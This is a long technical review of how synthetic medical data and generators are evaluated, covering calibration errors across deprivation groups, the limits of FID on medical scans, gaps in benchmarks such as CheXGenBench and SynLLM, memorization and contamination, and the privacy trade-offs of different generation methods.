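The clearest result concerns calibration. For each synthetic dataset, the researchers fitted a standard model of cardiovascular risk and applied it to the original cohort. They sorted people by predicted risk, plotted observed against predicted event rates, and measured how far the slope of the line was from 1. The model trained on the GAN's data had an error of 0.048 over the whole cohort. This was better than the 0.065 of a model trained on the original data, and the best result of the four generators. Within the deprivation groups, the errors were much larger:

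| Deprivation group | Original data | GAN | Hybrid | Diffusion | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most deprived) | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| 5 (least deprived) | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

The GAN's errors of 0.15 to 0.35 are unlikely to be due to chance. Each group has roughly 400 events, which makes the slope uncertain by about 0.05. With group errors this large, the overall error can be 0.048 only if the model overestimates risk in some groups and underestimates it in others, as in the diabetes example.

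The hazard ratios support this reading. A hazard ratio compares the rate of events in two groups after accounting for the other variables, so 1 means no difference. Group 4 had about the same risk as group 5 in the original cohort (1.03), but about half the risk of group 5 in the GAN's data (0.54).

Other hazard ratios changed direction. Ex-smokers had a higher risk than non-smokers in the original cohort (hazard ratio 1.44) but a lower one in the GAN's data (0.80). A researcher relying on the GAN's data would conclude that having smoked protects the heart. The diffusion model gave ex-smokers a hazard ratio of 23.7, while the masked model gave 1.31, close to the original.

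The last test used an algorithm designed to recover the causal graph from the data. PRIME-CVD has two independent starting points, age and deprivation, which no other variable causes. The algorithm did not identify both in any synthetic dataset. The graph from the masked model's data best matched the one from the original data, but in a typical run more than half of its links were spurious. This test is less reliable than the others because the algorithm assumes linear relations and sometimes can't determine the direction of a cause even from perfect data.

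The study shows that a generator can score well overall and still make serious errors. All four generators learned from scratch, and only from simulated data, so the study does not show that pre-training causes those errors. A language model that generates patients from its general knowledge could make the same errors or different ones. Training with a penalty on the correlation matrix, which many evaluators check, did not prevent errors in the subgroups.

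### The Fréchet distance for images

Researchers compare sets of images in a similar way, after turning each image into numbers. The standard measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). A network called Inception-v3, trained to sort everyday photographs into 1,000 categories, converts each image into 2,048 numbers, or features. For the real images, the evaluator calculates the mean of each feature (μ_r) and a matrix of how the features vary together (Σ_r), and does the same for the generated images (μ_g, Σ_g). The squared Fréchet distance is

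FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Lower is better, and 0 means that the means and the variation are identical.

FID may miss small lesions. Its features come from a network trained on pictures of dogs, cars and furniture, and that training did not require the network to learn the faint textures that distinguish a tumor from healthy tissue. FID also averages these features over the whole image, so a lesion in one corner has little effect on the average.

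The second reason is that the formula squares the differences between averages, which would be a problem even with a perfect network. Suppose that 5% of real scans show a lesion, that the lesion raises one feature by a full standard deviation, and that the generator never draws it. The feature's mean is then off by 0.05, and the missing lesion adds about 0.003 to the distance in total. A harmless change that raises the feature by the same amount in every image, such as a difference in brightness, adds 1, more than 300 times as much.

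*Metric Hub* (2026) adds that no FID value is good in absolute terms, and that values from different versions of the network can't be compared. It also warns that the features may not follow a normal distribution, but this is less serious because the same formula holds for a broader family of distributions (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*).

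FID also depends on the number of images used to calculate it. For the same diffusion model, Nishankar and colleagues got an FID of 169.5 with 25 images and 67.3 with 500. That difference is about as large as the one they found between this model and a much weaker one, so a published FID means little without the sample size.

### Tests on scans

Deo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Metrics that Matter*, altered real brain scans in known ways and checked which measures responded. When they blurred the edges of tumors, the estimated accuracy of a program that outlines tumors fell from 0.948 to 0.845, where 1 is a perfect outline. The team reports that FID and nearly all the other image measures hardly changed.

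The published heat map is weaker evidence for this than it seems. It shows standardized scores, and in every row one of the 19 measures scores about 4.24 while most of the others are close to −0.24. Any 19 numbers with one extreme outlier give these values when standardized. The map therefore shows that FID changed far less than that one measure, but not how much FID changed.

Nishankar and colleagues tested this more directly. They added noise either to a tumor or to a healthy area of the same size and shape in the same brain scan, then compared how strongly each measure responded. With features from the everyday-photograph network, the response was only 1.03 to 1.10 times as strong for the tumor as for the healthy tissue. With features from the radiology network, the ratio was 1.4 to 1.8.

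The radiology features also had weaknesses. They did not detect mild noise, although the photograph features did. When the researchers covered the center of real scans with a black square, the radiology-based measure placed these scans closer to the originals than the diffusion model's intact images were. Nishankar and colleagues regard this as robustness to artifacts, but a hospital might reasonably worry about a measure that reacts so little when the center of a brain scan is missing.

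FID can also improve when a set of images gets worse. Deo and colleagues sorted scans of brain arteries into three anatomical types, and FID improved when they removed the rarest, which made up a fifth of the images. It also improved when they replaced some images with copies of training images, which would be a privacy failure in a real project. Testing the scans on a task did not reveal the missing type either. The estimated accuracy of a program that outlines arteries fell only from 0.907 to 0.904, because the program worked about equally well on the remaining types and their proportions made little difference to its accuracy.

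Wu and colleagues tested whether a lower FID means more useful training data, using 24 versions of three image generators for the eye. For ten versions of a GAN, they added 75,921 generated photographs of eyes with glaucoma to the training data of two classifiers. The versions with a lower FID tended to produce worse classifiers. The rank correlation between FID and performance was 0.69, where −1 would be ideal. Computing FID with RETFound, a network trained on images of the retina, gave 0.64, hardly better. For the two diffusion models, with seven versions each, FID and performance were not significantly correlated.

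The reversal may not hold if fewer generated images are added, because the team used 29 for every real image with glaucoma, far more than the one or two that Shidani and colleagues recommend. The diffusion results also don't rule out a moderate link, because with only seven versions, a correlation would have to reach about 0.7 to be significant.

### Is there a better network?

Evidence is mixed on whether extracting the features with a network trained on medical images solves this problem. *Feature Extraction for Generative Medical Imaging Evaluation* (2023) compared 11 networks on the output of 16 generators and checked the rankings against the judgments of experts who tried to tell real images from generated ones. Rankings from networks trained on everyday photographs matched the experts' judgments, while those from networks trained on radiology images were unstable. The radiology network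 in the M3-Score study was trained on the same collection of images, but by a different method and without labels.

Two medical networks can also give conflicting results. *CheXGenBench* (2025) calculated the Fréchet distance for 11 chest X-ray generators with two networks, both trained on X-rays. Five generators all scored 0.001 with the older network but ranged from 54 to 122 with the newer one. *CheXGenBench* favors the newer network because it separates the generators more clearly, although a larger spread does not prove that the ranking is right.

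*Improving Medical Image Generative Models with Fréchet Distance Loss* (2026) trains generators to reduce the Fréchet distance directly, and its results favor networks suited to the type of scan. Once a generator has been trained to improve its score on a measure, a good score on it is no longer independent evidence of quality.

### What FID still does well

FID is useful for detecting large differences between sets of images. In the M3-Score study, it correctly ranked the diffusion model's brain scans (68), a weaker generator's brain scans (173) and chest CT images (320) by their distance from real brain scans. A newer measure based on CLIP, a network trained on captioned web images, put the chest images closer to real brain scans than the weaker generator's scans. With fewer than 500 images, FID also varied less between repeated samples than the radiology-based measure did.

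The strongest recent defense of FID is *From Natural Images to Medical Scans* (Georgiou, Kakogeorgiou and Brüningk, 2026), which compared CT and MRI generators trained from scratch with generators pre-trained on everyday photographs. The pre-trained generators had better FIDs. They also did better on disease classification and on a distance based on radiomics, which are standard measurements of shape and texture in scans. FID improved most, by 34% (from 55.5 to 36.5), for a generator that works directly on pixels, and by 14% for one that works on compressed images. However, the paper uses the classification and radiomics results as stand-ins for clinical quality, so their agreement with FID doesn't show that FID would get worse if a lesion were missing.

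An FID score is easier to interpret alongside reference values. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) reports the FID from healthy scans to a second set of healthy scans, to real diseased scans and to generated diseased scans. If the generated scans are as far from the healthy ones as the real diseased scans are, the size of the difference is right, but the difference may not resemble disease, because blur or noise could raise the FID just as much.

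### Expert ratings

Doctors can notice impossible anatomy that no distance measure detects, but they usually rate one image or record at a time. No single record in the diabetes example is wrong, so even a perfect reviewer would approve them all. Nearly all of Keough's simulated depression patients were also plausible individually, but whole groups scored too high. Deo and colleagues add that experts often disagree and that reviewing large datasets takes them a lot of time.

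Nishankar and colleagues describe the diffusion model's brain scans as difficult to tell from real ones by eye. They also measured coverage, the share of real scans that have a generated scan at least as close as their fifth-nearest real neighbor. The generated scans covered 38% of the real scans, while scans from a second set of real patients covered 97%. Most real scans therefore had no close counterpart in the generated set, which a doctor could not have discovered by looking at the images one at a time.

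Coverage depends on how the evaluator defines "close". It uses the distances between real images, whereas an older measure, recall, uses the distances between generated ones. When the researchers deleted 80% of the generated scans, recall rose from 0.09 to 0.31, because the remaining images were further apart and each counted as covering a wider area. Coverage fell from 38% to 15%, as it should. But copying also raises coverage, which rose to 98% when near-copies of real scans replaced half of the generated ones. A good score is therefore reassuring only if a separate check shows that the generator has not copied real patients' scans.

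## What do the benchmark datasets leave out?

The measures in the previous section compare synthetic data with a real dataset, so a good score means only that the synthetic data resemble the patients in that dataset. A benchmark gives researchers the same real data, the same split into training and test sets, and the same scoring measures, so they can compare generators on equal terms. Three recent benchmarks cover X-rays, diagnosis codes and small tables.

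### Whose patients the benchmarks contain

*CheXGenBench* tests 11 text-to-image models on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays of emergency patients taken between 2011 and 2016 at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital from earlier sections. The team trained nine of the models on the same 237,388 images and used two existing X-ray generators unchanged. The test set is 5,034 other images from the same collection. The scores cover realism, variety, agreement with the caption, privacy, and how useful the images are for training other models.

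*Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares five generators of diagnosis histories on MIMIC-III, which holds records of intensive care patients at a single hospital from 2001 to 2012. Each generator produced about 10,000 artificial patients, each with a list of codes from ICD-9, a standard system for coding diagnoses. The benchmark measures how often each code occurs, how easily a classifier separates real patients from artificial ones, and how well an attacker can identify patients from the training data. It has no medical prediction task.

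MIMIC-III averages 1.27 visits per patient, so at least 73% of its patients have only one. It therefore provides little evidence of whether a generator can model an illness over time. Its ICD-9 diagnosis codes are also out of date, since American hospitals stopped using them in 2015.

*SynLLM* (Ilaty, Shirazi and Homayouni, 2025) uses four kinds of prompt with 20 open language models and three public tables of 100,000 diabetes records, 5,110 stroke records and 418 cirrhosis records. It doesn't give the hospital, country or period for any table. The cirrhosis table can still be traced because its 418 rows and 20 columns match a well-known Mayo Clinic dataset from a trial that ran between 1974 and 1984.

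| Benchmark | Real patients | What it scores | Test at a site the generator never saw | Output without target data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CheXGenBench* | Boston emergency patients, 2011–2016 | Realism, variety, match to caption, privacy, training value | No | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Boston intensive care patients, 2001–2012 | Code frequencies, separability from real patients, privacy | No | No |
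| Ilaty and colleagues | Three public tables, origin not given | Column distributions, correlations, medical consistency, privacy, training value | No | Unclear |

### One hospital on both sides of the test

In all three benchmarks, the test data come from the same source as the generator's information about the target. A good score therefore shows that a generator can imitate that source, but not that its output would help a hospital with different scanners, patients or coding habits.

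The same few sources also recur outside the benchmarks. The Boston hospital supplied the training data for RoentGen, SynEHR and the second training stage of ChexGen, as well as the 4.6 million notes, described earlier, that language models rewrote. *Pixels Under Pressure* used CheXpert, from Stanford. When several studies that use the Boston data agree, part of the agreement may reflect one hospital's patients and not a general property of generators. The overlap in *CheXGenBench* extends to the scoring, because BioViL-T, the network that measures how well an image matches its caption, was also trained on MIMIC-CXR.

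Tests at a second site can give different results, as the fall in AUROC from public to private retinal photographs showed. Such tests are uncommon even for models that interpret images, where they are easier to run. Phuntsho and colleagues found that 97 of 322 (30%) published studies with a controlled comparison included an adapted model with external validation. Only 10 of the 705 studies in their review reported anything about calibration or uncertainty.

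Data from a second hospital would allow two different tests. If the generator has no data from hospital B, the test shows whether hospital A's synthetic patients are useful at B. If the generator receives B's records or statistics, the test shows whether its output moves from A's patients towards B's. A clinic that wants synthetic records of its own patients needs the second test, and none of the three benchmarks provides it.

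### Rare diagnosis codes

Earlier benchmarks of diagnosis generators often kept only the first three digits of each ICD-9 code, which reduces 6,955 codes to 1,071 categories. Uncomplicated diabetes (250.00) and diabetic ketoacidosis (250.11), an emergency that can kill, then become the same code. Jiang and colleagues kept the full codes and found that every generator lost many of the rare ones:

| Generator | Match of code frequencies (R², 1 is perfect) | Share of real codes that appear at least once |
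|---|---|---|
| MedGAN | 0.98 | 35% |
| HALO | 0.95 | 55% |
| Small GPT-2 model | 0.87 | 32% |
| PromptEHR | 0.87 | 25% |
| CorGAN | 0.62 | 21% |

MedGAN's code frequencies match those in the real data almost perfectly, although it never generated 65% of the codes. This can happen because common codes dominate R². Across ten groups of codes sorted by frequency, every generator did well on the most common group, but the match fell steeply from the fifth group on. By the seventh, it was close to zero for CorGAN and the GPT-2 model.

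The share of missing codes looks worse than it is, because the benchmark compares about 10,000 artificial patients with 45,517 real ones. If only one real patient has a code, even a perfect generator would leave it out of about 80% of samples of 10,000. A fair comparison would use the number of codes found in 10,000 randomly chosen real patients, but the benchmark does not include that figure. The differences between generators are more informative, since all five produced samples of about the same size.

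Some of the loss also comes from how the team drew the codes rather than from what the models had learned. The GPT-2 model could choose each code only from the 50 most likely candidates. For PromptEHR, the team multiplied each code's probability by the square of the code's frequency in the training data. This makes a code that is 100 times rarer than another 10,000 times less likely, relative to the other, than the model alone would. Jiang and colleagues had a good reason for the adjustment, since the original program matched the frequencies by copying codes from real patients. But it probably helps explain why PromptEHR generated only 1,772 different codes, a number that is hard to reconcile with their statement that PromptEHR copes well with rare codes.

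Including the rare codes also increases privacy risk, because a rare diagnosis can help identify a person. As the team added rarer codes to the evaluation, attacks meant to detect whose records were in the training data became more accurate for nearly all the generators.

*CheXGenBench* found a similar pattern in X-rays. For Sana, the best model, the Fréchet distance was 44.6 for healthy chests and 199.5 for "Pleural Other", a rare label for some abnormalities of the lung lining. Across 14 labels, the rank correlation between how common a label was and how well the models drew it was 0.947. Sample size may account for part of this pattern, because the Fréchet distance rises when there are few images. The "Pleural Other" label applies to 0.85% of the training images, so a test set with the same proportions would contain about 43 of them. The distance between two small groups of real X-rays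 with the label would show how much of the 199.5 is due to sample size.

Longer training did not solve the problem. Training Sana for 50 epochs instead of 20 made its output more varied for every label, but realism improved most for healthy chests.

### Has the model seen the data before?

A language model's pre-training data may include a public table. The model could then reproduce the table's distributions from memory and do well on the benchmark, but fail on data from a hospital that has never published its records.

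Statisticians have used the Mayo Clinic cirrhosis data as a teaching example for decades, and the data come with a standard package for R, a programming language for statistics. Copies of the rows and summaries of the columns are therefore likely to appear on many web pages and in many code collections.

One way to test for recall is to show a model the first rows of a published file and check whether it continues with the actual next rows. Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) ran such tests in *Elephants Never Forget* and found that language models had memorized many popular tables word for word. The models also predicted better on tables seen in training than on tables released later, although they still did reasonably well on the new ones.

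None of the three benchmarks includes such a test. Ilaty and colleagues count how many synthetic records are exact copies of real ones, which would catch a model that reproduces rows but not one that has memorized the average age or the share of patients who died.

Researchers must complete training and sign an agreement before they can download MIMIC, so its records are less likely to be in web text than a table that anyone can copy. But many papers publish summary statistics of MIMIC patients, and a model can learn those without being trained on the records.

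General medical knowledge can also produce a good score, even if the model recalls nothing from the dataset. SynLLM's diabetes table includes blood glucose and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months. Doctors use both to diagnose diabetes, so a model that knows this can invent records in which high values go with the diagnosis. A classifier trained on those records will do well on real patients from almost anywhere. The best AUROC in this test was 0.92, but that is weak evidence that the records resemble the people in this particular table.

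Foundation models do not always recall public data. VitalDB, a database of surgeries in Seoul, is openly available, yet the patients GPT-4o generated differed greatly from the real ones until the researchers added statistics to the prompt. The experiment can rule out recall because it includes output generated without target data.

Memorization is a concern for fine-tuned generators too. *CheXGenBench* generated ten images from each of 2,000 training captions and compared them with the original X-ray, using a network that judges whether two X-rays show the same patient. For 10% to 25% of the captions, depending on the generator, at least one image scored above 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests memorization but does not establish it, because the network may also give high scores to different patients with the same findings, and the benchmark reports no comparable figure for captions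 the generators had never seen.

### Separating the evidence from the prior

To find out how much a generator uses target data, an evaluator has to compare its output with and without that data. The three benchmarks do not make this comparison clearly.

*CheXGenBench* doesn't test any model before it is trained on X-rays. Sana's final Fréchet distance was better than that of Flux, a much larger model (54 versus 122), but we can't tell whether Sana learned more from the Boston images or started closer to them. Comparing tuning methods doesn't help either, because the team fully fine-tuned only models with fewer than a billion parameters and used LoRA only for larger ones. Any difference could come from the method, the model's size or its original training.

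The benchmark by Jiang and colleagues contains no general language model with its pre-trained knowledge intact. Its GPT-2 model has a non-standard size and a vocabulary made of diagnosis codes, so it brought no knowledge from web text. The benchmark therefore does not measure how a foundation model's pre-trained knowledge mixes with a hospital's data.

SynLLM comes closest to testing what models generate from pre-trained knowledge alone. Its four prompts contain, in turn, a few example records, column descriptions, column descriptions plus statistics, and medical rules. According to the main text, the prompt with column descriptions contains no example records, so its output would be close to the models' prior. But the template for this prompt in the appendix includes example records, and the template for the rules prompt lists averages and percentages for the columns. If the templates are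 right, every prompt contained evidence from the target data.

As a rough check, we averaged the published quality scores of the 14 models that worked with all four prompts on the diabetes table. The mean was 0.62 with example records, 0.62 with descriptions, 0.60 with statistics and 0.60 with rules. These averages give little support to the paper's conclusion that prompt structure is a main driver of quality. The models may have relied mostly on pre-trained knowledge. The score may also be too coarse to show a difference, because SynLLM rescales its measures between the worst and best results. A score of 1 therefore means the best result in the comparison, not a match with the real table.

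*CheXGenBench* and the benchmark of diagnosis generators can't separate grounding in the target data from pre-trained knowledge, and the same is probably true of SynLLM. Individual experiments, such as the lock-in and VitalDB studies, have separated the two better.

A benchmark could go further by changing the target data. For example, an evaluator could remove patients from a public table until 30% of those left have diabetes, instead of 10%, and give the model the remaining records. A model that follows these records should produce a diabetes rate of about 30%. One that recalls the published table would stay near 10%, and one that relies on its prior knowledge would produce the same rate for both versions.

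### Models tested on text written by models

The benchmarks for X-rays and diagnosis codes compare synthetic data with data from real patients, but in other studies, models write the test data as well. May, Greß and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models*, tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could extract information from letters about lung cancer patients. Privacy law and the restrictions on MIMIC-IV made real letters hard to use, so the researchers defined 14 variables for each of 240 invented patients, and o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote letters that contained them.

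Gemini correctly extracted 99.5% of the values from sets of 40 letters in 4 minutes, compared with 98% in 134 minutes for a person. May and colleagues call their results an upper-bound estimate because one language model was reading fairly clean text generated by others. They also put a typing error, an ambiguity or contradiction, and a missing value into each of 40 letters. The typing errors did not lower accuracy, but the other two kinds of flaw, which are common in real records, lowered it substantially.

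Using different models for writing and reading avoids having a model grade its own text, but both learned from much the same public text, so they may share assumptions about what a medical letter contains. If the writing model never uses local shorthand, the benchmark can't show whether the reading model understands it.

Generated texts may also contain clues that real ones lack. If a model always describes urgent cases in similar words, a classifier can learn those words and do very well on other texts from the same model. Something similar probably explains why the chest X-ray classifier trained on Nano Banana images did much better on held-out generated images than on real ones.

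The labels can be circular as well. To train a system that sorts patients' messages by urgency, a developer may ask a language model to write an urgent message and then label the result "urgent". Passing a test made this way shows that a classifier can recognize what the language model writes when asked for an urgent message, but a nurse might not consider that message urgent.

Apartsin and Aperstein (2026), in *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, survey systems trained on LLM-generated clinical texts, including ambulance reports, nurses' handovers and patients' messages. They conclude that the field's main limitation is that most studies test on held-out synthetic text. Having a second model check the output may not help, because a model with the same weaknesses can approve the first one's errors. *CheXGenBench* relied on this kind of check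 for a public set of 75,649 generated X-rays, using a medical AI model, HealthGPT, which rated only 0.83% of the images as low quality.

These systems can still be useful. Apartsin and Aperstein built several for kinds of communication that have no labeled real data, such as radio reports on casualties. Developers can use synthetic text to find out whether a system can work in principle before anyone collects real recordings, but they can't use it to measure how often the system would be wrong in an ambulance.

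Circularity is most serious when researchers look for new findings. May and colleagues also asked Gemini to propose hypotheses from the letters. One was that patients with two gene changes have a higher risk of severe bowel inflammation during immunotherapy. An oncologist judged that the data correctly supported all five hypotheses proposed from 80 letters, but only one of the five proposed from 160. But the patients are invented, so even a well-supported association can come only from the researchers' table, from chance, or from what the models that wrote the letters associate with lung cancer. The oncologist also rated the hypotheses for biological plausibility, but this doesn't add independent evidence, because the models learned from the same medical literature as the oncologist.

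### The case for a synthetic benchmark

Real records are also imperfect test data because they show only what somebody wrote down. If a model lists a disease that is not in the chart, the evaluator can't tell whether the model is wrong or the chart is incomplete. *Synthetic Hospital* avoids this problem by establishing the facts first. The team took 5,602 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, extracted the diagnoses and findings, linked them to standard medical codes, and grouped the questions into 1,268 patients with several visits each. Every diagnosis can be traced to its source question. Anyone may download the records because they describe no real person.

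The test is for models that read records, not models that generate them, and it is difficult. The best of ten models scored 0.73 out of 1 for reconstructing a patient's list of diagnoses. Every model was fairly good at finding relevant parts of the chart, but the best summary score was only 0.55. Because all the models read the same charts, comparing them is useful even if the patients are not typical.

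The evidence that the records are realistic is weaker. Ten physicians each looked at five real and five synthetic records and identified 53% correctly, close to guessing. With 100 judgments, the true rate could be between about 43% and 63%, and the physicians saw only five of the 1,268 synthetic patients. The team had also converted the real records, which came from MIMIC-IV, into the layout of the synthetic ones and removed sections that only one group had. This was sensible because the layout would otherwise have revealed which records were synthetic, but it means the physicians did not judge whether the records look like those of a real hospital.

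The team also checked the links between diagnoses, which determine what findings count as relevant to a specialty. The system contained 111 of 119 links that a physician had listed in advance. A physician had added 15 of the 111 by hand, so the automatic method found 96, or 81% of the 119. The team has not yet measured how many of the system's other links are wrong.

*Synthetic Hospital* does not deliberately include the omissions, contradictions and documentation errors that help make real charts hard to read. The same kinds of flaw lowered Gemini's accuracy on the cancer letters. The dataset's mix of diseases comes from exam questions, which may include too few rare or unusual cases.

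Contamination is possible here too. The team keeps the answers for 268 patients secret, and no question appears in more than one part of the benchmark. But the questions come from public material, so they and their answers may have been in a model's pre-training data. The language model Kimi 2.5 also helped build the benchmark by extracting the diagnoses and writing the patients' profiles and timelines, and its reasoning version scored highest at reconstructing the list of diagnoses. Its lead over GPT 5.3 was only 0.03, and Opus 4.6 wrote the best summaries, so this is weak evidence that Kimi's role in building the benchmark gave it an advantage.

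A benchmark like this is most useful for ruling out weak models before a hospital tests the rest on its own records. It can't replace that testing, because the benchmark's patients weren't meant to have the same mix of diseases as any real population.

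## What brings generated data closer to the target, and at what cost?

If generated patients differ from a hospital's own, the hospital can narrow the gap by giving the generator more information about its patients. TabGen-ICL does this by choosing example records that cover what the output lacks, and LoRA does it by training the generator on part of the real table. ClinGen varies the topics and styles in the prompt but adds little information about any one hospital. Other methods range from using no patient records to training on every available record. Methods that come closer to the target use more data from real patients, which creates a privacy risk.

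### Patients built from medical knowledge

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient-Zero*, generated 60,000 records covering 98 diseases without starting from any real ones. The method has four steps:

1. A language model turns reference material about a disease into a standard outline.
2. An ordinary program draws the patient's age, sex, income, habits and other attributes at random, using frequencies from medical sources, and rejects impossible combinations.
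3. The language model describes how the symptoms developed in that particular patient.
4. It adds detailed examination results.

After each step, fixed rules check details such as dates and physiological ranges, and a language model checks whether the parts of the record agree. The generator then rewrites any part that fails.

Lai and colleagues compared this with asking the same models for a record directly. The medical consistency score rose from 71 to 99 out of 100 with GPT-5, from 79 to 99 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 71 to 98 with Claude Sonnet 4. With GPT-5, completeness, the share of required sections and fields in a record, rose from 76 to almost 100.

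Real records from MIMIC-IV scored only 45 for completeness, so the artificial records are much tidier than real ones. Lai and colleagues call this idealization bias. It suits teaching cases, but it is an error for a hospital that wants realistic substitutes for its charts. Expert reviewers may even favor idealized records. Four physicians judged 61% of the generated records and 75% of the real ones to be written by people, and they tended to suspect a record was artificial when it was incomplete or disorganized.

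The patients' attributes did not differ significantly from the epidemiological figures (p = 0.86), as expected, because the program drew them from those figures. Lai and colleagues limit their claim to selected marginal distributions and did not try to reproduce the patients of a particular hospital. The clinic from earlier sections could get its 10% disease rate right by replacing the published frequencies with its own, but this would not reproduce the relations the clinic left out.

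Training Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on the synthetic records raised its score on a set of medical exam questions from 61.0% to 85.0%, compared with 83.5% after training on real data. The questions test general medical knowledge, so this result does not show how closely the synthetic patients resemble those of any hospital.

### Descriptions in the prompt

A hospital can add knowledge of its own data to the prompt without adding more records. Xu, Muralidhar and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *The Prompt is Mightier than the Example*, measured how many examples such knowledge can replace. They used GPT-4o and non-medical tables: points on textbook curves, 13 pictures made of dots, and measurements of oxygen in salt water. They compared prompts with no added knowledge to prompts that gave the range of each column, the ranges and a description of the pattern in words, or both of these and the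 exact equation.

GPT-4o needed 40% to 90% fewer examples to reach the same quality when it was also given a description of the data. For 60 points from a picture of a dinosaur, telling the model that they form a dinosaur cut the Hausdorff distance from 18.5 to 7.7. The Hausdorff distance between the generated and target points is the largest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. The pictures are a well-known public dataset, so the word "dinosaur" may have helped GPT-4o recall the data.

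Adding more knowledge sometimes made the generated data worse. For the curve y = x + 2 sin(x), the error was 0.40 without added knowledge, 0.14 with the ranges, 0.12 with the description, and 0.57 with the exact equation. Descriptions such as "bullseye" and "wide lines" also made some pictures worse. These are the pictures' names in the dataset, although Xu and colleagues call them misleading. GPT-4o probably drew a different bullseye from the one in the dataset. A clinic that asks for "typical heart failure patients" has the same problem, because the phrase is accurate but leaves the model to fill in what is typical.

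### Statistics, rules and a filter

In *Adaptive refinement and prompt-guided conditioning for clinically realistic LLM-generated synthetic pediatric data*, Alomari (2026) tried a more detailed prompt on 9,220 intensive care records from a Chinese children's hospital. The task was to predict from the first 24 hours whether a child would stay longer than three days.

The prompt gave separate statistics for short and long stays, including the range, average and quantiles of the numerical columns. It also listed the strongest correlations and the pairs of columns that together best predict the length of stay. Unlike the prompts in the lock-in experiments, it included the frequencies of categories such as hospital departments. CTGAN generated the only example records, three for each outcome, so no real record went to a language model.

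Alomari then filtered the output. After removing invalid records and near-duplicates, a program compared the histogram of each numerical column with the real one. It scored each artificial record by how often its values fell in ranges with too many artificial patients, deleted the records with the highest scores, and repeated this until the columns were close enough to the real ones. A classifier trained on real data then removed records whose outcome didn't match its prediction. Together, the filters removed 41% to 49% of the 4,000 records per run.

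A filter like this could correct the clinic's 40% disease rate. If 400 of 1,000 artificial patients are sick, deleting 333 sick patients leaves 67 sick out of 667, or 10%. But a filter can't add cases that the model never generates, like the missing fraud cases in the lock-in study.

After filtering, Claude Opus 4.1 and a GPT-4.1 mini model fine-tuned on CTGAN's records produced training data about as good as that from CTGAN and TVAE, two generators trained on the real table. TVAE's AUROC was still 0.04 higher than the fine-tuned model's, and real data gave a higher AUROC than any of the generators. For the two categorical columns, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (lower is better) was 0.08 for TVAE and 0.17 for CTGAN, and the OpenAI models mostly fell between the two. Alomari did not test the prompt without the frequencies, so we can't tell how much they helped.

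Adding the filtered records to 20% of the real training data gave better predictions than all the real data alone on nearly every measure. But a hospital with only that 20% could not expect the same gain, because CTGAN, which supplied the examples, was trained on the full training set. The test patients also came from the same hospital as the training data, so the study doesn't show whether the records would help at other hospitals.

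### Training only on the hospital's records

A generator trained from scratch has no pre-trained prior to overcome, but it usually needs many records. RLSyn, from *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Synthetic Data Generation* (Espinosa-Dice, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), was designed for smaller datasets. One network outputs an average and a spread for each numerical column and a probability for each diagnosis. The program draws an artificial patient from these, and a second network scores how real the patient looks. The first network then makes high-scoring patients slightly more likely. A limit on the size of each change is meant to avoid the instability of generative adversarial networks.

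The team compared RLSyn with EMR-WGAN, a generative adversarial network, and EHRDiff, a diffusion model. They used 180,746 hospital stays from MIMIC-IV and a much smaller diabetes dataset, AI-READI, with 4,537 days of measurements from 1,067 people:

| Measure | EMR-WGAN | EHRDiff | RLSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on real patients, MIMIC-IV (death within a year) | 0.764 | 0.906 | 0.902 |
| AUROC on real patients, AI-READI (type 2 diabetes) | 0.747 | 0.871 | 0.873 |
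| Error in correlations, MIMIC-IV | 11.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Error in correlations, AI-READI | 1.35 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| AUROC of a privacy attack, MIMIC-IV | 0.498 | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| AUROC of a privacy attack, AI-READI | 0.501 | 0.601 | 0.544 |

RLSyn and EHRDiff were about equally useful for prediction. RLSyn matched single columns slightly better on MIMIC-IV, while EHRDiff reproduced the correlations between columns better on both datasets. On AI-READI, classifiers trained on their output did as well as one trained on real data (AUROC 0.870). The team used the same kind of score to choose the settings of most generators, so the published AUROCs may be somewhat optimistic.

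AI-READI has 18 times as many people as the clinic has records, so the result doesn't show that RLSyn would work with 60 records. Although several US sites contributed to AI-READI, the team split the pooled data instead of holding one site out.

The four methods also differ in what they reveal to the company that runs the language model:

| Method | Information from the target | What the model's provider receives | Source of the test data |
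|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-Zero | None | Nothing about real patients | No target hospital |
| Prompts by Xu and colleagues | Example rows, ranges and descriptions | All of it | The same tables |
| Prompt and filter by Alomari | Detailed statistics; records to train CTGAN and a classifier | Statistics and CTGAN's artificial records | The same hospital |
| RLSyn | All training records | Nothing, because it uses no language model | The same pooled sites |

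### The risk of copying patients

The privacy attack in the RLSyn study guesses that a known person was in the training data if their record is unusually close to an artificial one. It did no better than chance on MIMIC-IV, but on the much smaller AI-READI dataset it had some success against EHRDiff and less against RLSyn. EMR-WGAN resisted the attack on both datasets, probably because it had learned the data poorly, so a good privacy score means little if the generator has low fidelity.

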